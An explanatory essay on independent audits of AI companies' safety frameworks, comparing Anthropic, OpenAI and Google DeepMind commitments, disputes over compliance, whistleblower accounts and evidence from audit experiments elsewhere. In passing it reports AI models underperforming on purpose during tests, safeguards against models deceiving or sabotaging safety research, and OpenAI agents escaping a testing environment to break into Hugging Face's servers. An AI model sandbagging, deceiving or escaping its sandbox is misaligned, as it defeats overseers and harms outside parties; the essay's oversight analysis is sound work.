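# Should independent auditors check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments?

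## What AI companies have promised and what an audit would check

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, publish safety frameworks. These are their own rules for assessing and limiting their most capable models' severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first framework into effect that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

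The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the companies are still the main judges of whether they keep them. A developer writes the rules, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and tells the public how it did. Supporters of independent audits want an outsider to check the developer's account. How much an auditor could establish depends on the wording of the promises, which varies a great deal.

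### Inside a safety framework

In its framework, a company describes a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous, explains how it will test for it, names the safeguards it would need at that level, and assigns someone to decide whether work goes ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold in each. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than 2021 tools did. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Staff run automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance, and can follow them with slower studies, including laboratory work. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders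 can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Critical models also need safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April, has a similar structure. Its thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level so that staff can prepare before a model reaches that level. Releasing a model at a critical level requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function," which Google DeepMind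 does not identify.

Anthropic has moved furthest from this pattern. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, lists for each threshold the measures the company plans to take itself and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. For example, if a model could seriously help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections or better ones. These include filters that screen for dangerous exchanges and rewards for people who find ways around them. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it estimates the overall risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide how to act on it.

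AI companies also borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track draw partly on Meta's framework. Its reports on capabilities and safeguards also parallel Anthropic's.

An auditor would have to decide which document to check a company against. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in separate documents. A company could therefore meet its legal framework but not its voluntary one.

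### Five kinds of check

The word "audit" covers several activities that answer different questions.

Self-reporting is a company's own account of its conduct. Internal audit is a check by company staff who are separate from the people they check and who report to the board. Google DeepMind promises something close to internal audit. It commits to assessing its adherence to its framework at least once a year and having its corporate governance bodies review the result. Whether this counts as internal audit depends on who does the assessment, which the framework does not specify.

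A third-party evaluation is outside testing of a model's abilities or safeguards. OpenAI has given some outside testers models with the safety measures removed, and has let others read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working toward an answer. Testers have used this access to catch models underperforming on purpose. They could not have used it to learn whether OpenAI's leaders had followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice, because the evidence for that is in meeting minutes and emails.

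A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a company did what its own framework says. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, whatever the company promised. A developer could pass either one and fail the other, for example by keeping every promise in a weak framework, or by missing a reporting deadline while its safeguards are excellent.

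### What the frameworks provide for outside review

The three companies' clauses differ in who does the checking and, above all, in whether the company can decline.

| Company and subject | Who reviews | What they see | When | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Outsiders whom Anthropic selects and its trustees approve | The full report, apart from legally necessary redactions | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the trustees ask | "will" |
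| Anthropic: adherence to procedures | A third party | Unspecified | About once a year | "will" |
| OpenAI: capabilities and safeguards | Third-party testers | Unspecified | If OpenAI deems it warranted and suitable testing is available | "will," on those conditions |
| OpenAI: evidence before the Safety Advisory Group | Independent experts | That evidence | When the group chooses | "may" |
| Google DeepMind: risk assessment | External experts or other outside parties, including governments | Unspecified | "as needed" or "where appropriate" | "may," or no firm verb |

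Of the three, only Anthropic has promised a compliance audit. It will commission a review of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments," and the review will not cover outcomes. Anthropic does not state which commitments are the main ones, what records the reviewer may open, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result.

Anthropic's plan for outside review of its Risk Reports is much more detailed, and amounts to an adequacy assessment. Reviewers judge how strong the reasoning is, whether the information is sufficient and whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. They must keep confidential information private but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. However, they work from the report, and Anthropic promises only "some time"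 for follow-up questions.

The duty to hold such a review is also narrow, because it covers only highly capable models. A model qualifies when Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. For less capable models, Anthropic says it "will work toward" outside review. But since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, has been able to demand a public or private review, even for these models, and to veto the choice of reviewer. That may prove the most useful part of the arrangement, since the managers don't control the decision.

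OpenAI writes that the public should be able to trust in its "adherence to this policy," but the policy's clauses on outsiders cover models, safeguards and scientific evidence, not whether OpenAI follows the policy. Employees can report suspected violations, which the company promises to investigate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company intends to involve external organizations as its approach develops, but doesn't state their role. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The framework's wording supports this conclusion, since no sentence in it requires the company to consult an outsider on any particular matter.

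### A precise promise and a vague one

One of Anthropic's current promises shows what a compliance auditor would do. It covers models used inside the company that could pose risks through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) or through automated research. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analyzed.

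The auditor would start with a dated list of the models employees were using and compare it with computing logs, because a model missing from the list could never trigger the rule. For each model, the auditor would want the evaluation results, any memo or minutes in which staff weighed the risk, and the earlier public analyses for comparison. The auditor could ask the Responsible Scaling Officer and the people who ran the evaluations when they first saw the model as a step up, and put the same question to researchers who used it every day, who might remember things differently. The auditor could also rerun a sample of the evaluations on a saved copy of the model to check the recorded scores.

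The auditor could then find that Anthropic published on time, that it published a certain number of days late, that no model met the condition, or that the records are too poor to tell. The word "determining" is a weakness in the commitment because the deadline is counted from when Anthropic reaches a conclusion, so a company could delay the deadline by delaying its conclusion. An auditor could not call this a breach, but could still report, for example, that a model's scores jumped in March and nobody assessed them until May.

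In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed findings of this kind about itself. Its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval in its policy ran out, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Whether or not that is right, anyone with the policy and the two relevant dates could have established that the evaluations were late.

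Under OpenAI's clause on expert advice, the Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence before it. OpenAI would comply whether the group consulted experts on every release or on none. An auditor could usefully count the consultations, but no count could show a breach. The same is true of Google DeepMind's promise to involve experts "as needed," unless the company records when it thought they were needed.

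Some promises fall between these extremes, committing a company to a definite action but defining key terms loosely. OpenAI's rule on Critical models is the most important of these at present. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that by August 7 it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On August 18 it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many Astra workloads had stopped, while others continued under stricter security. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model met the Critical threshold.

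To check whether OpenAI did "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, an auditor would need the date on which the company finished specifying them and a log of every Astra training job before that date. The auditor would also have to interpret the commitment. The duty to halt might begin when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, or only when it confirmed that Astra had. "Development" might or might not include small training runs and safety tests. It is also unclear whether "specified safeguards" requires only a written standard or safeguards that already work. Publishing an interpretation of these terms would help the public even if the auditor found no breach, because it would make the rule clearer for the next model.

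OpenAI may settle the matter by changing its framework. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level.

### When a company rewrites the promise

Compliance audits have a gap because a company can change a promise before breaking it. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety commitments is the hardest case so far.

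Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 ended that unilateral commitment. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The company also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask what kind of argument for safety a developer should be able to make.

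Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

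The case against the revision is that a unilateral commitment to stop matters most when rivals do not stop, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment in anticipation of that situation. The replacement depends on facts about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others as a reason not to stop. OpenAI already allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it decides how much risk is acceptable. In Anthropic's defense, a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to withdraw it openly. The new policy also obliges Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. But candor does not answer the critics' complaint,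 which is about protection. Anthropic's argument would be stronger if it could expect to verify whether the new conditions are met.

If Anthropic had released a model in March 2026 without safeguards that its old policy required, the release would have breached that policy but not necessarily the new one. An auditor checking against the policy in force would find nothing wrong, provided that Anthropic had followed its rules for amendments. Those rules require the board to approve changes in consultation with the trustees, and the company to publish the new version, with a log of the changes, no later than the day it takes effect.

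The log also records smaller changes, some looser and some stricter. After the evaluations that came in three days late, Anthropic doubled the interval to six months, saying that haste had been lowering their quality. In 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards must withstand, and it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger in advance. In July 2026 it cut the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. But it also gave the trustees their power over outside reviews, and it must now say when it has redacted something. Google DeepMind's latest revision mostly made its rules stricter, recommending higher security for several kinds of dangerous model and adding a new tier of lower thresholds.

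### Do audits reward weak promises?

These cases support a general objection. If auditors grade companies against their own commitments, the easiest way to get a clean report is to promise little or promise vaguely. Anthropic could be three days late only because it had set a deadline. A company that had promised to run evaluations "periodically" could have done the same thing and passed. The developer with the most precise framework would then get the bad publicity, and its lawyers would have good reason to remove the numbers from the next version.

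The incentive is real, but its strength depends on what the auditor reports. A bare pass or fail would do the damage the objection predicts. An auditor could instead sort the framework's clauses into those the company kept, those it broke, and those nobody could break. A report that put half the clauses in the last group would embarrass a company more than a short delay would. The auditor could also list every amendment since the previous audit and test the company's conduct against both the old and new wording. A company could still withdraw a promise, but readers would learn whether the company had been about to break that promise.

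A company could faithfully keep a clear promise and still not do enough to prevent a catastrophe. Judging whether a promise is enough requires an adequacy assessment, in which the auditor has no fixed text to check against. Google DeepMind warns that its own risk assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis," and Anthropic observes that one party's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a safeguard is sufficient in a way that they could not disagree about a date. Companies may eventually give auditors more documentation to assess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls this an aspiration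 and is still working on the rules.

So far, only Anthropic's framework includes both kinds of check, and the two are loosely connected. The yearly compliance audit excludes outcomes by design. The outside review of Risk Reports covers outcomes, but for most models it happens only if Anthropic volunteers or the trustees insist.

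## Whether companies' own reports are enough

The fullest argument for compliance audits comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, and its collaborators. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, start from the fact that the people who carry out a safety framework know whether the company is following it, and hardly anyone else does. Customers, governments and rival developers are in the dark, and so to a lesser degree are the company's own board and most of its staff. The argument for sending in an outsider depends on four claims:

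1. People who rely on the promises cannot check them from public material.
2. Companies have reasons to let promises slip or to describe their conduct favorably.
3. No existing check closes the gap.
4. An audit would close enough of it to justify the cost.

Miles Brundage, one of the paper's fourteen authors, was the lead author of an earlier paper, published in 2020, on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can verify. The 2020 paper proposed third-party auditing, partly to calm an AI arms race, since a developer that can see its rivals keeping to common standards has less reason to cut corners. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 to promote audits and run pilots.

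In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that people don't need to agree about how dangerous AI is to agree that companies shouldn't "check their own homework." Even normal technologies like electricity and the internet gave rise to industries that test electrical goods and protect card payments. He adds that AI gets far less outside scrutiny than technologies that could kill far fewer people in one accident. That comparison is rough because it uses scores he asked AI systems to produce, and he warns readers not to take the details too seriously. The analogy with electrical goods supports more than checking whether a company keeps its own commitments, since a laboratory tests every manufacturer's heaters against the same standard. Brundage wants auditors to apply common standards as well as check each company's claims.

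### What outsiders can check

In 2023 and 2024, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from sixteen companies, including commitments to test models for dangers, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine from public material whether the companies had kept these commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text, and searched what every company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

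Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 52%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Three indicators covered this commitment: cybersecurity, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The companies averaged 17% on it, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

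These figures measure only what companies disclose publicly. Most of the commitments did not require a company to publish anything, a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models, so a low score does not prove bad conduct. Nor does a high score prove good conduct, because it rests on the company's description of itself. But the study is quite a strong test of whether outsiders can check companies' promises. Four researchers applied a detailed scoring guide to hundreds of documents, and for many pairs of company and indicator they still could not tell whether the company had done what it said.

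Wang and colleagues would like companies to disclose more, for example by reporting, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it. This would cost less than an audit and settle many simple questions. But a company should not publish the details of how it secures its model weights, and it almost certainly won't publish the minutes of an internal safety committee. An auditor could read both and publish only the conclusion.

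Watchdog groups run into the same limits. One of the broadest scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company did better than a C+, and three of the four that did not answer the survey received an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Readers cannot easily tell how much those Fs reflect bad practice rather than unanswered survey questions.

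The Midas Project, another watchdog group, looks for specific breaches by comparing a company's published rules with what the company discloses about a new model. In February 2026, it accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

### Reasons to let a promise slip

Keeping a safety promise can delay a release, which costs money and gives rivals time. Companies also have reasons to keep their promises, including their reputation, their staff's goodwill and, in California, the law. Two disputes at OpenAI give some idea of how companies respond to these pressures.

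The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that its Preparedness Framework calls for when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating. The safeguards are meant to prevent a model from, for example, acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy.

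The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for such autonomy and relies on proxies. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI could be fined if it violated its own. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

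The public documents that prompted this dispute are not enough to settle it. It would help to know when OpenAI adopted its reading of the rule. If the Safety Advisory Group settled on that reading well before the release, OpenAI was probably applying a badly drafted clause in good faith. If nobody mentioned autonomy until staff were writing the safety report, the clarification looks more like an excuse. Dated drafts and minutes would probably show which happened. An auditor would still have to judge whether the proxy tests were good enough, which is harder than establishing when the decision was made.

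The other dispute came to light through leaked emails. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Two months later, journalists obtained the emails, in which two employees had warned top executives, months before the break-in, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which Business Standard also carried. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI says it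 is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

Other insiders have made similar complaints. Five people told reporters that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He was well placed to compare OpenAI's promises with its practice, because he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve model releases. He thought OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without taking enough care (Beijing News, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*, 2026).

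None of these insiders has publicly identified a clause that OpenAI broke, and poor monitoring does not necessarily breach one. The emails are good evidence that release dates conflicted with safety measures and that, at least once, the release date took priority. Both disputes concern only OpenAI, which may attract more leaks and scrutiny than its rivals. Anthropic's disclosure of its late evaluations in 2024 shows that a company will sometimes report its own lapses. But that lapse was small, and outsiders cannot know whether companies report large ones as readily.

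### Whether existing checks are enough

Internal audit is the most serious alternative to an outside audit. Company staff already understand the systems, and they can read sensitive records without adding a new risk of leaks. If they report to the board, they can also bypass the executives. The two OpenAI employees took their warning to the people responsible for the release schedule, and an internal auditor could have taken it to the directors instead.

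Homewood and colleagues suggest using internal reviews to complement outside ones. A company would first run an internal review to find and fix problems cheaply, then bring in an outsider with more independence and more experience of managing risk in other industries. How much the outsider adds depends on who needs convincing. A board that wants the truth can learn a great deal from its own auditors, but a government or a rival has less reason to believe them. Rivals' trust matters because some companies, including OpenAI, take competitors' safeguards into account in their frameworks, and one company's internal audit will not persuade another that it isn't skimping on safety.

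Employees who speak out have supplied the most revealing evidence so far, including the emails about testing. But outsiders learn about a problem this way only when an employee notices it, has proof and accepts the personal risk. Silence could mean that the company is keeping its promises or that its staff are afraid to speak.

The question of whether companies' own reports are enough has become more pressing since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programs on the safety team. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that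 the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told, with no details and nothing in writing, that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR. Balesni heard a similar complaint about talking too much to outside safety organizations, and denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang's stated offense was opening an executive's email. Wang had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and said that the IT department never acted on a request to remove that access. OpenAI maintains that each broke the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond the work with METR. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which the company shared with reporters, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

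Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details. Even if its account is accurate, colleagues who heard only that three safety researchers had been fired may now be more careful about what they say to outsiders. That would weaken whistleblowing as a check, but it would also weaken the case for audits, since auditors depend on employees who talk to them. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI says it remains committed to working with outside evaluators.

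Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, sometimes before release. They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that few private auditors have. But they do not audit whether companies keep their promises. They might have been able to determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods, but not how OpenAI's staff understood the rule when they approved the release.

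METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came closer to an audit. OpenAI let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine its internal records, and their report revealed a good deal about the scale of the attack and the agents' misbehavior. This is better evidence than any analogy with accounting that outsiders can learn something useful inside an AI company. However, the researchers described their investigation as brief. OpenAI requested it after the attack, and it examined that incident rather than whether the company had kept its promises. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would give outside evaluators wider access.

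### What an audit would cost and what it would add

Homewood and colleagues expect audits to make companies more compliant, both because auditors may catch mistakes and because audits may change how employees behave. Research on auditing in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they know an audit is coming, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from their managers. Nobody has yet shown that these effects carry over to AI companies.

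AI companies are likely to worry most about leaks. An auditor may see how a company protects its weights, which suppliers it uses and when it plans to release a model, and a careless or dishonest auditor could pass this on. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The danger is therefore real, but we can't tell how likely it is without knowing how many outside firms had access. Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting the auditors, logging every file they open, splitting access among several people and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. They also point out that banks and cloud providers hire private reviewers to find security weaknesses. OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls, so it already accepts some risk of leaks.

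Audits also take time. Senior managers have to negotiate the terms, employees have to sit for interviews, and lawyers may want to check each document before the company shares it. Some of this work is the same whatever the company's size, so audits burden small developers most. Doing an internal review beforehand and assigning one employee to handle the auditor's requests would reduce the burden.

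Employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation or believe that a confidentiality agreement binds them. The company also has a legal reason for caution. If an audit shows that managers knew about a danger and did nothing, a plaintiff could use that finding as evidence of negligence. Homewood and colleagues propose anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections and clear instructions about what staff may tell the auditor. OpenAI's staff would probably want those instructions in writing after the October dismissals.

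How much this costs and achieves depends on the design. Homewood and colleagues outline three versions, which a company could combine.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | The same, with a firm that tests AI models | The same, with experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Public documents, organization charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | Also internal reports, approval emails and staff interviews | Also everyday messages, system logs and tests of the models |
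| Method | Grade the framework's clauses as written | Turn key promises into a short list of checks | Turn the promises into a detailed list of checks |
| Made public | That an audit took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

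The checks are meant to turn a vague promise into something an auditor can mark yes or no. Suppose a company promises to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. The auditor could check whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, reviews the threats every quarter and meets to discuss the safety case after each release. A company could pass all three checks and still have an inaccurate safety case, but the auditor would at least know whether anyone was looking after it.

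The minimalist version is hard to defend. An accounting firm with little knowledge of AI would read the organization chart and the board minutes, and the public would learn only that the audit had taken place. It would not have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's reasons for reading the rule as it did are more likely to be in internal reports and approval emails. The "more ambitious" version would reach those records, and staff interviews might have brought out the warnings about testing. Even then, the public would get only the overall result, and "compliant" would not show how OpenAI read its own rule, which is the question in dispute. For outsiders to benefit, the auditor would have to publish its interpretation of any contested clause. Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and his coauthors have proposed AI Assurance Levels, four grades of how much confidence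 an audit can support.

A yearly schedule also looks too slow. OpenAI's models went from their first High rating in cybersecurity to Critical between February and September 2026, so an auditor who visited each January would have missed the entire rise. Homewood and colleagues consider audits triggered by a planned release or a major incident, and warn that companies would resist any that delayed a launch. An audit could instead begin when a model crosses a threshold, without having to finish before the release. That might avoid most of the resistance, but the auditor might not find a breach until the public already had the model.

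Homewood and colleagues judge that audits are worth the cost, but they do not estimate the fees, the staff hours or the likely improvement in compliance. Their claim is plausible for the largest developers, which can afford audits and whose mistakes could do the most harm. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission audits, which could supply the missing figures if the companies publish them.

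## What makes an auditor independent and well informed

Anthropic has promised to commission a yearly compliance audit of itself. A company that commissions an audit can usually choose the auditor, negotiate the fee, write the rules the auditor applies and decide what the public may read. Any of these powers can bias the result, so an auditor that accepts no money from a developer still isn't independent if the developer can stop it from publishing.

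AI companies have not agreed on what independence requires. The accord between the White House and leading AI companies, released in September 2026, calls for outside assessments but does not specify who qualifies to do them or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in how those gaps are filled.

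### Hired auditors and outsiders

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied what makes audits of AI systems work. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared thirteen existing audit systems, including ones for organic food, children's toys and nursing homes. They distinguish internal oversight, by people who work for the company or have a contract with it, from external oversight, by people with neither tie. A consultant hired by the company counts as internal, even if everyone calls the result a third-party audit. If the company also decides what the auditor may examine, and nobody has to act on the findings, they warn that the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one by the company's own staff. By their definition, Anthropic's compliance audit will be internal oversight.

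HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired a consulting firm to audit its product. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. By contrast, the news organization ProPublica had no ties to the maker of a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the maker had no say in what ProPublica published. ProPublica reported that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

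Outsiders have this freedom but often get poorer access. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing or related work. None of the in-house auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of hired auditors and half of the outsiders did. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and their experience was in fields such as hiring, insurance and credit, so the percentages are only a rough guide to frontier AI. Good access did not guarantee results either, as four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company never made.

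### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The written rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

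For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat pollution auditors' measurements at factories. They found that 29% of the audit readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

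Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the rules for 233 randomly chosen factories out of 473. They assigned each one an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

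Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations.

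The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. By 2019 it had still not introduced the on-site rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019).

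The conflict of interest should carry over to AI, since an auditor that wants repeat business from OpenAI has much the same reason to be lenient as one that wants it from a textile mill. Raji and colleagues cite similar findings on car inspections, credit ratings and supply chains. The remedy is harder to copy because Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a few companies build frontier models and few auditors know enough to assess them. A lottery among two or three candidates would still stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but it could also assign one without the right expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would.

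Rechecks and accuracy bonuses would work for facts, such as a report's date or a test score, but not for judgments about whether a safeguard is adequate. The experiment also took place where a regulator could punish offenders, and an honest report on an AI company might change little if nobody could act on it.

### Who audits the auditors

The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of public companies, and gave it the power to investigate and fine them. Companies still hired and paid their auditors, but the board now checked the auditors' work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors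 the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies.

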